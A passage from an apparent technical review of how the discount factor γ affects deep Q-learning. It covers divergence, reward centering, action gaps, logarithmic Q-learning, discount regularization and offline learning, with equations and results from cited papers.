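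A network also generalizes, so an update in one state changes its outputs in others, including the state that supplies the target. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method that learns from its own estimates in this way can create a loop that pushes those estimates towards infinity.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the loop with an example that has one weight $w$ and two states. The estimated value is $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second, the first state leads to the second, and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Updating the first state moves its estimate from $w$ towards $2\gamma w$, which changes the weight in proportion to

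$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If γ is above 0.5, this change has the same sign as $w$, so every update pushes the weight further from 0. Updates to the second state help pull the weight back toward 0. If that state leads to itself and gets as many updates as the first, the combined change is proportional to $(6\gamma - 5)w$, so the weight grows only if γ exceeds 5/6. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives an example with the same threshold, in which the estimates diverge even with a target network.

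The "deadly triad" is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning about a policy other than the one that produced the data. DQN has all three, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" (2018) measured how often its estimates diverge, using 57 Atari games and 336 combinations of settings, with three runs of each. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true Q-values lie between −100 and 100, so any output outside that range was certainly wrong.

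With plain Q-learning targets, which have no separate target network, 61% of runs passed the limit of 100 at some point, compared with about 10% with the Double DQN target. The number of observed rewards in the target also mattered. A target that adds up $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping multiplies the network's own estimate by $\gamma^n$, which is 0.99 for one step and 0.90 for ten. Among the plain Q-learning runs, 94% passed 100 with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets.

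The estimates did not grow without limit in any run. They often climbed past a million, then typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly once it has a second adjustable weight. Its values rise sharply at first and then settle at the correct value of 0.

Runs with impossible estimates usually scored worse, though some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with outputs around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training. All runs used γ = 0.99, so the experiments do not show how the problem changes with γ. The limit of 100 also misses smaller overestimates, such as an output of 50 in a game where the true value is 2.

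### The part of the value that every state shares

In a task that never ends, accurate Q-values become harder to learn as γ approaches 1. The agent in the previous section that scores one point every ten decisions has Q-values of 0.54, 9.5 and 99.5 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Its average reward is 0.1 per decision, and each Q-value is about 0.5 less than 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1, 10 and 100 at these discount factors.

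Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a general form of this split, which goes back to David Blackwell's work of 1962. For a fixed policy in a continuing task whose long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state,

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s) + e_\gamma(s)$$

Here $v_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward per step. The term $\tilde v(s)$ is the total by which rewards after $s$ exceed or fall short of the average, and $e_\gamma(s)$ is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. Q-values split in the same way. The term containing $\bar r$ is the same in every state, so it does not affect the choice of action.

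In one example, three states form a loop from A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Shared part, 1/(1−γ) | What remains for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 1.1, −1.1, −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 1.1, −1.0, 0.0 |
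| 0.99 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 1.0, −1.0, 0.0 |

The values of states A and B differ by about 2 at every γ, but the part they share grows from 5 to 100 as γ rises, and would reach 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An approximation error of 1% of the value is about 0.05 at γ = 0.8, which is too small to matter. At γ = 0.999, a 1% error is about 10, five times the difference between the states.

The shared part also takes time to learn. If the estimates start at 0, each full round of updates adds one more step of reward, so after $n$ rounds the estimate equals a fraction $1-\gamma^n$ of the correct value. Reaching 95% takes 299 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 2,995 at γ = 0.999, and longer if each update moves the estimate only part of the way.

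Reward centering removes most of the shared part by subtracting an estimate $\bar R$ of the average reward from each reward. In Q-learning, the error and the two updates become

$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\delta, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\alpha\delta$$

where η sets how quickly the average adapts. A plain running average of the observed rewards would be simpler, but it measures the average reward of the exploring agent, whereas Q-learning estimates the values of the greedy policy. If $\bar R$ is wrong by an amount $k$, a shared part of $k/(1-\gamma)$ remains in the values. The update with δ comes closer to the right average in this case.

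Naik and colleagues ran one test on a queueing task in which jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. They recorded the size of the highest Q-value in the states the agent visited late in training.

| γ | Q-value with centering | Q-value without centering | Uncentered value times 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
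| 0.8 | 0.17 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 26.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 268 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 1,434 | 1.4 |

Without centering, the values correspond to about 2.7 points per step at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 the same reward rate would give a value near 2,700, so the estimate of 1,434 suggests that the estimates were still climbing when training stopped. Performance in this task deteriorated at large γ for a broad range of step sizes without centering, but not with it. The same happened in two control tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum (using a DQN).

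Centering does not carry over directly to games that end. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is the fastest route. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) therefore converted six Atari games into continuing tasks. It removed the time limit, treated the restart after the last life as an ordinary step and subtracted 1 point for each lost life. Centering raised DQN's average reward by 10.8% across the six games, with changes in individual games ranging from −2% to +26%.

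They also raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 in simulated robot tasks, using four algorithms designed for continuous actions. Performance fell in most cases. On one task with a humanoid robot, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random behaviour. Centering made the decline at high γ much less sharp but did not prevent it, although it had done so in the smaller tasks of Naik and colleagues. The shared part of the value is therefore one reason training suffers at high γ, but there must be others. A high γ does not always harm training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* reports successful runs with γ = 1.

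### Action gaps along a chain

The greedy action depends on the action gap, and γ determines how this gap varies with the distance to a reward. Consider a long row of states with a reward of 1 at the left end and no other rewards. The agent moves one state left or right at each step, with certainty. If it needs $n$ steps to reach the reward, moving left has a Q-value of $\gamma^{n-1}$. Moving right costs one step and puts the agent one state further away, so its Q-value is $\gamma^{n+1}$. The action gap is

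$$\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^{n+1} = \gamma^{n-1}\,(1-\gamma^2)$$

The gap at 50 steps is therefore $\gamma^{49}$ times the gap at one step.

| γ | Gap one step from the reward | Gap 50 steps from the reward | Second gap as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0011 | 0.6% |
| 0.96 | 0.078 | 0.011 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 95% |

At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in one output does not change the agent's choice in states near the reward, but it can reverse the choice 50 steps away. At γ = 0.999, the gaps between the actions' Q-values are nearly equal along the chain, but they are tiny compared with the Q-values themselves, which are close to 1, so an error of 0.01 can reverse the choice anywhere. Moving left is the best action at every γ, and the discount only changes how accurate the estimates must be for the agent to find it.

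Before 2019, many researchers attributed the difficulty of learning to small action gaps. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposed update rules that lower the values of inferior actions without changing the optimal policy. One of these rules markedly improved performance in a simulated bicycle task.

### The 50-state experiment

In small grid tasks, van Seijen and colleagues found that the best discount factor γ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a low γ can be the right choice for some tasks. But methods that generalize between states tend to fail at low γ when rewards are rare. To find out why, they built a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end. The left action moves the agent left with probability 1 − p and right with probability p, and the right action does the reverse. Only the two ends give rewards, which are set so that the left action is best in every state at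 every γ.

The performance measure was 1 if the greedy policy moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise. The policy that maximizes the discounted return always scored 1, so the metric gap was zero and any lower score meant that learning had failed. The experiment also removed exploration by updating every state and action in turn, with a step size of 0.001, and recorded performance over the first 10,000 sweeps and after 100,000.

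The estimates came from tile coding, which describes a state by features, called tiles, that are each active for $w$ neighbouring states. With $w$ = 1 this is a table with an entry for each state. With $w$ = 5, an update in one state also changes the estimates of its neighbours. The features could represent the correct Q-values exactly for every width and every γ. The table worked at every γ, but with wider tiles the final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, and this threshold rose with tile width. This links the failure to generalization across states.

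They then tested two explanations for why low discounts fail, both based on the action gap. If the gaps are too small, multiplying all the rewards by 100 should help, since it also multiplies the gaps by 100. If the gaps are small relative to the Q-values, adding 100 to every Q-value should hurt, since it leaves the gaps unchanged. Neither change made a significant difference.

The second result seems to conflict with the argument for reward centering, which is that large shared values cause poor learning. But the tests differ in scale. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their robot tasks, which raises the values by 10,000 at γ = 0.99 if the task never ends. This caused severe failures in almost all of the tasks. Their agents also used neural networks and learned from limited experience, while the chain experiment used features that could fit the values exactly and updated every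 state many thousands of times.

Van Seijen and colleagues proposed instead that low discounts fail because the gaps differ too much in size from state to state. They measured this by the action-gap deviation,

$$\kappa = \text{standard deviation of } \log_{10}(\text{action gap})$$

taken over all states whose gap is not zero. A κ of 1 means that gaps typically differ from their average, on this logarithmic scale, by a factor of ten. For the first 50 states of the deterministic chain above, κ is about 0.06 at γ = 0.99, 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 4.3 at γ = 0.5.

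They suggest that the harm occurs because training on squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in all states, whereas a correct policy needs much smaller errors where the gap is small. This would also explain why two of the tests changed nothing. Larger rewards scale up the errors together with the gaps, and adding a constant to every value leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged. They note that the explanation needs further experiments.

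### Learning on a logarithmic scale

If uneven gaps are the problem, making them even without changing the optimal policy should help. On the deterministic chain, a logarithm does exactly this, because

$$\ln \gamma^{n-1} - \ln \gamma^{n+1} = -2\ln\gamma$$

at every distance $n$. At γ = 0.9 the gap is 0.21 both next to the reward and 50 steps away. Logarithmic Q-learning therefore stores the mapped value $\tilde Q = f(Q)$, where

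$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x + \gamma^k) + d$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ scale and shift the result. The term $\gamma^k$ keeps the logarithm finite when a Q-value is 0, and it sets the smallest value the method can represent accurately, roughly the value of a state $k$ steps from a reward of 1. If $k$ is too large, actions with a Q-value of 0 map to large negative values, and the gaps become uneven again.

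To update the estimate, the method converts the stored value of the next state back to the ordinary scale, adds the reward and takes the logarithm of the sum:

$$U = r + \gamma \max_{a'} f^{-1}\bigl(\tilde Q(s',a')\bigr), \qquad \tilde Q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(f(U) - \tilde Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

This works if every action has a certain outcome. With random outcomes, averaging logarithms gives too low an answer. If a target is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, its true average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The remedy is to do most of the averaging on the ordinary scale, with two step sizes:

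$$\hat U = f^{-1}(\tilde Q) + \beta_{\text{reg}}\bigl(U - f^{-1}(\tilde Q)\bigr), \qquad \tilde Q \leftarrow \tilde Q + \beta_{\text{log}}\bigl(f(\hat U) - \tilde Q\bigr)$$

With a small $\beta_{\text{reg}}$, the intermediate target $\hat U$ stays close to the current estimate. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short distance, so it causes little error.

The logarithm is also undefined for negative values. Adding a large constant to every value avoids this but leaves the gaps between action values uneven. The full method splits each reward into a positive and a negative part and learns a separate mapped value for each. To choose actions, it converts both back to the ordinary scale and subtracts the negative part's value from the positive part's. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the result converges to the ordinary optimal Q-values, provided that $\beta_{\text{reg}}$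 shrinks to 0 and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions for Q-learning.

On the 50-state chain, the new method performed well at all discount factors, although the gaps became even for only the positive part of the value. The researchers suggest that the uneven gaps in the negative part did so little harm because a distant gain can be worth many steps to reach, whereas avoiding a loss usually depends on the next few steps.

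LogDQN applies the method to Atari by doubling the DQN's output layer, with one half for the positive part and the other for the negative part. The comparison covered the 55 games with published human scores, and the emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. In a search on six games over γ from 0.84 to 0.99, DQN did best at 0.99 and LogDQN at 0.96. LogDQN's effective horizon was therefore 25 decisions, or 1.7 seconds, a quarter of DQN's.

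Van Seijen and colleagues report strong performance at γ = 0.96 and take it as support for their hypothesis about uneven gaps. The Atari evidence is less direct than the chain experiment because LogDQN changes the output scale, the number of outputs and the step sizes as well as γ. They doubt that a smaller metric gap alone explains the result. Performance was worse at much lower discounts, such as 0.1 and 0.5, perhaps because the other settings came from a DQN tuned for 0.99.

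### Rescaling large values

The general approach of learning on a transformed scale comes from Pohlen and colleagues, who used it to remove reward clipping. They object that clipping can change which policy is best. In a simplified bowling game with one throw, for example, clipping gives the maximum reward to any throw that hits at least one pin.

Pohlen's method keeps the raw rewards and compresses the Q-values with the function

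$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

where ε is a small constant. According to *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the term εz makes the inverse function Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small error in the network's output cannot turn into an unlimited error in the Q-value. The target has the same form as in logarithmic Q-learning, with $h$ in place of $f$:

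$$y = h\Bigl(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\bigl(\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a';\theta^-)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Without the ε term, a Q-value of 10 becomes 2.3, 1,000 becomes 31 and 10,000 becomes 99. This compression helps a lot with raw scores and a γ of 0.999, which the Atari agent of Pohlen and colleagues used.

The square root does little to even out the gaps, however. Near zero, $h$ is almost linear with a slope of one half, so it roughly halves gaps between small values. On the deterministic chain at γ = 0.9, the gap 50 steps from the reward is 0.6% of the gap next to the reward before rescaling and 0.8% afterwards, whereas the logarithm makes the two equal. Pohlen's function suits tasks with large values, and the logarithm suits tasks with distant, rare rewards and a low γ.

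*Agent57* (2020), a later Atari agent, also passes its Q-values through a squashing function to make them easier for a network to approximate. The network therefore outputs compressed values, and a reader has to apply the inverse function before comparing them with discounted returns. The result is still inexact in a game with random outcomes, because the network learns an average of compressed returns. For positive returns, the inverse of that average is below the true expected return, just as exponentiating the average logarithm of differing numbers gives less than their ordinary average.

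## Lower discounts as a regularizer

An agent with little data often does better by its designer's own measure when trained with a lower γ, despite drawbacks such as the metric gap and uneven action gaps. The usual explanation is that a lower γ limits overfitting, in which a learning method fits accidents of its data that will not recur. Any change that limits overfitting is a form of regularization. Amit and colleagues use the term discount regularization for training with a discount γ below the evaluation discount $\gamma_e$.

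### The planning-loss bound

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates a model of its task and then plans in that model. The agent knows the rewards, but it estimates the transition probabilities for each state and action from the frequencies of $n$ observed next states. It then computes the policy that is optimal in the estimated model with discount γ. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between this policy's value in the real task and the best possible value, both computed with discount $\gamma_e$.

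Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon in training and $H_e = 1/(1-\gamma_e)$ the one in evaluation. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

$$R_{\max}\,(H_e - H) \;+\; 2R_{\max}\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

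The first term bounds the loss from planning with too short a horizon in a perfectly accurate model. Raising the discount from $\gamma$ to $\gamma_e$ increases the weight of a reward at delay $k$ from $\gamma^k$ to $\gamma_e^k$, and these increases, summed over all delays, equal $H_e - H$.

The second term bounds the loss from estimation error. The value of a next state lies between 0 and $R_{\max}H$, so the error of an average over $n$ observed next states grows with $H$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent relies on such averages at every step, and the accumulated errors contribute another factor of $H$. The logarithm appears because the averages must be accurate for every state, action and candidate policy at once, and with more candidates, one is more likely to look good by luck.

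A longer training horizon shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If $c$ is the square root, the bound is $R_{\max}(H_e - H + 2cH^2)$, which for a fixed $c$ is smallest at $H = 1/(4c)$. Since $c$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, four times as much data doubles this horizon. For a task with 10 states and 2 actions, with all 1,024 possible policies as candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is smallest at γ ≈ 0.77 with 2,000 observations of each state-action pair and at γ ≈ 0.88 with 8,000.

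These values are too conservative to use in practice. For γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, the first term alone is $90R_{\max}$, although no policy can be worth more than $100R_{\max}$. At $\gamma_e = 1$ the first term is infinite, so the bound does not cover undiscounted scores. The bound still shows why the best training discount should rise with the amount of data.

Jiang and colleagues credit a late-2000s paper by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss when the model is inaccurate because the planner approximates. Jiang and colleagues' own result concerns models that are inaccurate because data is scarce.

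### Fewer policies to overfit

The set $\Pi_\gamma$ contains every policy that is optimal at γ for at least one possible choice of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the transitions do not affect which policy is optimal. Unless two actions tie for the highest reward in some state, $\Pi_0$ contains only one policy, and bad data about transitions cannot lead the agent to a different one.

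For γ close enough to 1, the set has at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ members, or 256 of the 1,024 policies in the example. The set is this large because almost any policy is optimal in a world where its action in each state leads permanently to the best-paying state and every other action leads permanently to a poorer one. With a long enough horizon, that permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward.

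Jiang and colleagues also prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some task. If a policy is optimal in a task at γ = 0.9, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slower copy of that task, where the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise moves as before. This is because every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slow copy at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ = 0.9. The construction does not work for lowering γ, because it would need negative probabilities.

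The count depends on the agent knowing the rewards, because if the rewards could vary as well, every policy could be optimal at every γ. For this case the paper derives a second bound from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can match random noise. In simulations this measure rose steadily with γ, but the paper does not prove that it always rises.

Its experiments used 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, and an evaluation discount of 0.99. The agent learned a model of each task from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions. As the planning discount γ increased, the planning loss fell and then rose. The best γ went up with the number of runs in almost all the tasks, but its average was still well below 0.99 with 50 runs. In a separate test, the policy's value in the estimated model kept improving as γ rose, while its value in the real task improved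 and then got worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The pattern also appeared when the planner had an exact model but could only sample from it. On the RockSample benchmark, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs before acting, each up to a maximum depth. An intermediate depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

A designer cannot compute the best γ from the bound without knowing the true task. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, planning with part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. Over 10,000 random tasks, none of the fixed settings 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 did best at every data size, and cross-validation came close to the best of them at each size. However, a model estimated from a small test set understates the randomness in the task, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than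 it is.

### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

A DQN does not build a model, so this bound does not apply to it directly. Amit and colleagues analysed a method closer to DQN, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which uses bootstrapped targets to estimate the value of each state under a fixed policy. If $V(s)$ is the estimate for state $s$ and θ the adjustable weights, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr)\nabla V(s)$$

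where $\nabla V(s)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise $V(s)$. To rewrite the update with the higher discount $\gamma_e$, take the factor $\gamma/\gamma_e$ out of the bracket:

$$\alpha\bigl(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr) = \alpha\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left(\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r + \gamma_e V(s') - \frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}V(s)\right)$$

The last term is a little more than $V(s)$, and the excess can stand on its own:

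$$\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}V(s) = V(s) + \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)$$

Since $V(s)\nabla V(s)$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12 V(s)^2$, the excess acts as a penalty on the square of the estimate. TD learning at γ therefore makes exactly the same changes to the weights as TD learning at $\gamma_e$ with a step size of $\alpha\gamma/\gamma_e$ and the loss

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s)\right)^2 + \lambda V(s)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

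where the algorithm holds $V(s')$ fixed, as in any bootstrapped target. If both versions start from the same weights, they have the same weights after every update.

For γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient λ is 0.05, the rewards are multiplied by 1.1 and the step size falls to 0.909α. Suppose that $V(s)$ is 2, $V(s')$ is 1.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 1.35 − 2 = 0.35, and multiplying by α gives an update of 0.035. At $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, the TD error is 1.1 + 1.485 − 2 = 0.585. The penalty subtracts 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, and multiplying the remaining 0.385 by the step size of 0.0909 again gives 0.035.

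A penalty of 0.05 looks small, but bootstrapping magnifies it. In a task that pays 1 at every step forever, the scaled rewards alone would give a value of 110 at $\gamma_e$ = 0.99. With the penalty, the estimate settles where

$$V = 1.1 + 0.99V - 0.1V$$

which gives $V = 10$, the correct value at γ = 0.9.

Amit and colleagues prove the same result for SARSA, a method that estimates the Q-values of a fixed policy. The algebra uses only the fact that the next state's estimate stays fixed during the update, so it also holds for a squared-error Q-learning update, where that estimate is the maximum over actions. For targets that add up $m$ observed rewards before bootstrapping, the penalty becomes

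$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma_e^m - \gamma^m}{2\gamma^m}$$

For $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, the penalty with ten-step targets is 0.80, sixteen times the one-step penalty. The equivalence between lowering the discount and adding a penalty is less complete with multi-step targets, because the $m$ observed rewards are still discounted by $\gamma$ and only the bootstrapped part uses $\gamma_e$.

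The penalty applies to the network's output, while ordinary $L_2$ regularization penalizes the squares of the weights. The two are the same when a table stores one value per state and all states appear equally often in the data. In other cases, the penalty on a state is proportional to how often it appears in the data, so a state that never appears has no penalty. Amit and colleagues therefore expected discount regularization to help less when the data is uneven.

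### Tests on grids and simulated robots

They tested this on random 4 × 4 grids with a mean reward of 1 in one goal square and a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 in each of the others. Moves failed with a probability that varied from square to square. In most tests the agent moved at random, and the algorithm had to estimate the value of each square at $\gamma_e$ = 0.99. Each result is an average over 1,000 grids.

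With few runs of data, TD learning at a lower γ came significantly closer to the true values at γ = 0.99 than learning at 0.99 did. With LSTD, which solves for the values directly instead of by small updates, regularization helped at every data size. A standard $L_2$ penalty helped about as much as a lower γ. Scoring the estimates by whether they ranked the squares correctly, instead of by their distance from the true values, gave similar results.

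With 400 sampled transitions, a lower γ helped more when the samples covered the states evenly, as the analysis of the penalty had predicted. It also helped more when the process mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's location still depended on its starting point after many steps. Two runs of 50 steps then represent the whole grid poorly, so the estimates vary more between datasets. In a further test, the agent used its estimates to improve its policy over five rounds. Lower discounts and $L_2$ penalties worked about equally well, and combining them could work considerably better than using either alone.

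In their deep-learning experiments, Amit and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a Q-network alongside a separate policy network. They trained it for at most 200,000 steps on MuJoCo robot tasks, with values of γ from 0.1 to 1, and judged the final policies by undiscounted return over new episodes. With 200,000 steps the best γ was around 0.99, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better. The $L_2$ penalty, which they tested at γ = 0.999, helped less than lowering γ on some tasks and more on others, especially with the fewest steps. Because results varied between tasks, they recommend searching over γ for each task and amount of data.

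The robot results show that a shorter horizon can raise an undiscounted score despite the metric gap, but they do not show that regularization is the cause. TD3 collects its own data, so changing γ also changes which states the agent visits. The grid tests avoid this problem by using a fixed random policy, but they have only 16 states.

### Unequal regularization

Sarah Rathnam and co-authors have developed the main objection to discount regularization. It starts from another way of writing a lower discount. If $T$ holds the estimated transition probabilities, then

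$$\gamma T = \gamma_e(1-\varepsilon)T, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma_e}$$

In *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove that planning with discount γ gives the same optimal policy as planning with discount $\gamma_e$ in a modified environment, where the agent jumps to a random state with probability ε at each step. For γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, ε is 1/11. *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, by Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), extends the proof to any distribution over the states the agent jumps to, as long as that distribution is the same for every state and action. The jump then adds the same constant to the value of every action, which does not change which action is best in a task that never ends.

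This kind of regularization makes actions look more alike than they do in the data, because it assumes that each one leads to the same random place one time in eleven. That assumption is poor in a task where actions have very different consequences.

The strength of the regularization is also a problem. A standard way to regularize transition estimates is to add imaginary observations to the real ones, known in Bayesian statistics as a Dirichlet prior. Imaginary observations should carry most weight where real ones are few. With a lower γ, their weight is always ε, so their number grows with the data. A state-action pair that the agent has tried $N$ times receives the equivalent of

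$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}N = \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}N$$

imaginary observations, which is 0.1N in the example. The table compares this with a prior that always adds ten.

| Real observations of a state-action pair | Imaginary observations at γ = 0.9 | Their weight | Weight of a fixed prior of ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

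The 2021 paper could not confirm that this does harm in practice. It used three small tasks to compare a lower discount with a Dirichlet prior and with a method that plans for occasional random actions. The Dirichlet prior had no clear advantage on uneven data, a result the paper calls inconclusive. The source of the data did matter. In a task with a small reward at one end of a row and a large reward at the other, a lower γ was the best method when the data came from random actions, but none of the three methods helped as more of the data came from the optimal policy.

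According to the 2024 paper, a uniform prior of fixed size did better than discount regularization across its test environments. The paper also offers remedies that set the amount of regularization separately for each state and action, either by adjusting the estimated transitions or by adjusting the Q-learning update without a model. Rathnam and colleagues extended the model-based version to tasks with continuous states. They note that researchers commonly use a lower or even zero discount factor in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data is scarce.

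The analysis of Amit and colleagues raises a similar concern for a DQN. Some states appear in the replay buffer far more often than others, and the implied penalty on each state's outputs is proportional to how often that state appears. The outputs for rarely seen states are therefore both the least reliable and the least regularized.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

The amount of data matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded experience and cannot try anything new. Errors that an ordinary DQN would discover by acting on them can therefore persist. Most offline methods use pessimism, lowering the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly.

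*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a lower γ has two effects in this setting. The first is the regularization that Jiang and colleagues described. For an algorithm that is already pessimistic, the paper's bound on the loss again has one term that falls as γ rises and one that grows. The growing term is larger when the dataset is small or poorly covers the situations that the best policy would visit, so the best γ is lower in both cases.

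A lower γ is also a form of pessimism. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, an adversary can send the agent to any state, and the agent wants the policy that does best in the worst case. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, whatever the agent has just done, so its choice adds the same term to every action's value. As in the random-jump argument, the best policy is therefore the one that is optimal in the estimated model at the lower discount $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma_e$.

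Hu and colleagues use this to prove that a lower γ alone can guarantee good performance if the data covers the best policy's behaviour. In their guarantee, ε shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ transitions in the dataset, so γ approaches $\gamma_e$ as the data grows. They report that γ made a large difference in small random tasks and on D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. A lower γ helped on small datasets when added to existing pessimistic methods, and on large datasets when used without any other form of pessimism.

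The objection about unequal regularization applies here too. The imaginary adversary is as likely to strike after an action that appears a thousand times in the data as after one that appears once. Methods that subtract an uncertainty estimate from each Q-value penalize the rarer action more. Lowering γ doesn't make this distinction, which may be why it suits large datasets with good coverage when it is the only safeguard.

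### Incomplete observations

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) examines how the best γ depends on what the agent can see. It derives a planning-loss bound that depends on how much an agent's actions can change its next state and how much the values of different states differ. If actions have no influence on the next state, a myopic agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. The new bound is tighter than Jiang and colleagues' bound when the estimated model is fairly accurate or when γ is close to 1.

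One experiment on partial observability used 10,000 random tasks with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer observations, down to a single one. The Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy, tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. With a single observation, γ = 0 was enough to find the best policy. The loss from a short horizon also shrank as the agent could distinguish fewer states.

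Another experiment used PPO instead of a Q-network to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task that gives 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. It covered five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents for each combination. Without noise, agents with γ = 0.98 scored highest. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any γ.

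This is one simple task, and the noise may have harmed training at high γ for reasons outside the theory. But the setting resembles Atari in one way, because a DQN that receives only four frames cannot see everything that determines what happens next.

### Raising γ during training

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that gathers data as it trains should raise γ over the course of training. Amit and colleagues trace this idea to 1997 work by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch, and note that OpenAI used a similar schedule in large-scale training.

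In 2015 Vincent François-Lavet, Raphaël Fonteneau and Damien Ernst applied the idea to DQN on Atari. They found that gradually increasing γ to its final value reduced the number of learning steps, and that changing the learning rate at the same time worked better. Lefebvre and Durand cite this work as a sign that even a simple rule for adjusting γ can have a large effect.

BBF, a 2023 agent designed to learn Atari games from about two hours of play, raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997 during training, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 decisions to 333. Over the same schedule, it reduces the number of observed rewards in each target. BBF also uses a larger network and periodically resets part of it, so its high scores do not measure the effect of the γ schedule alone.

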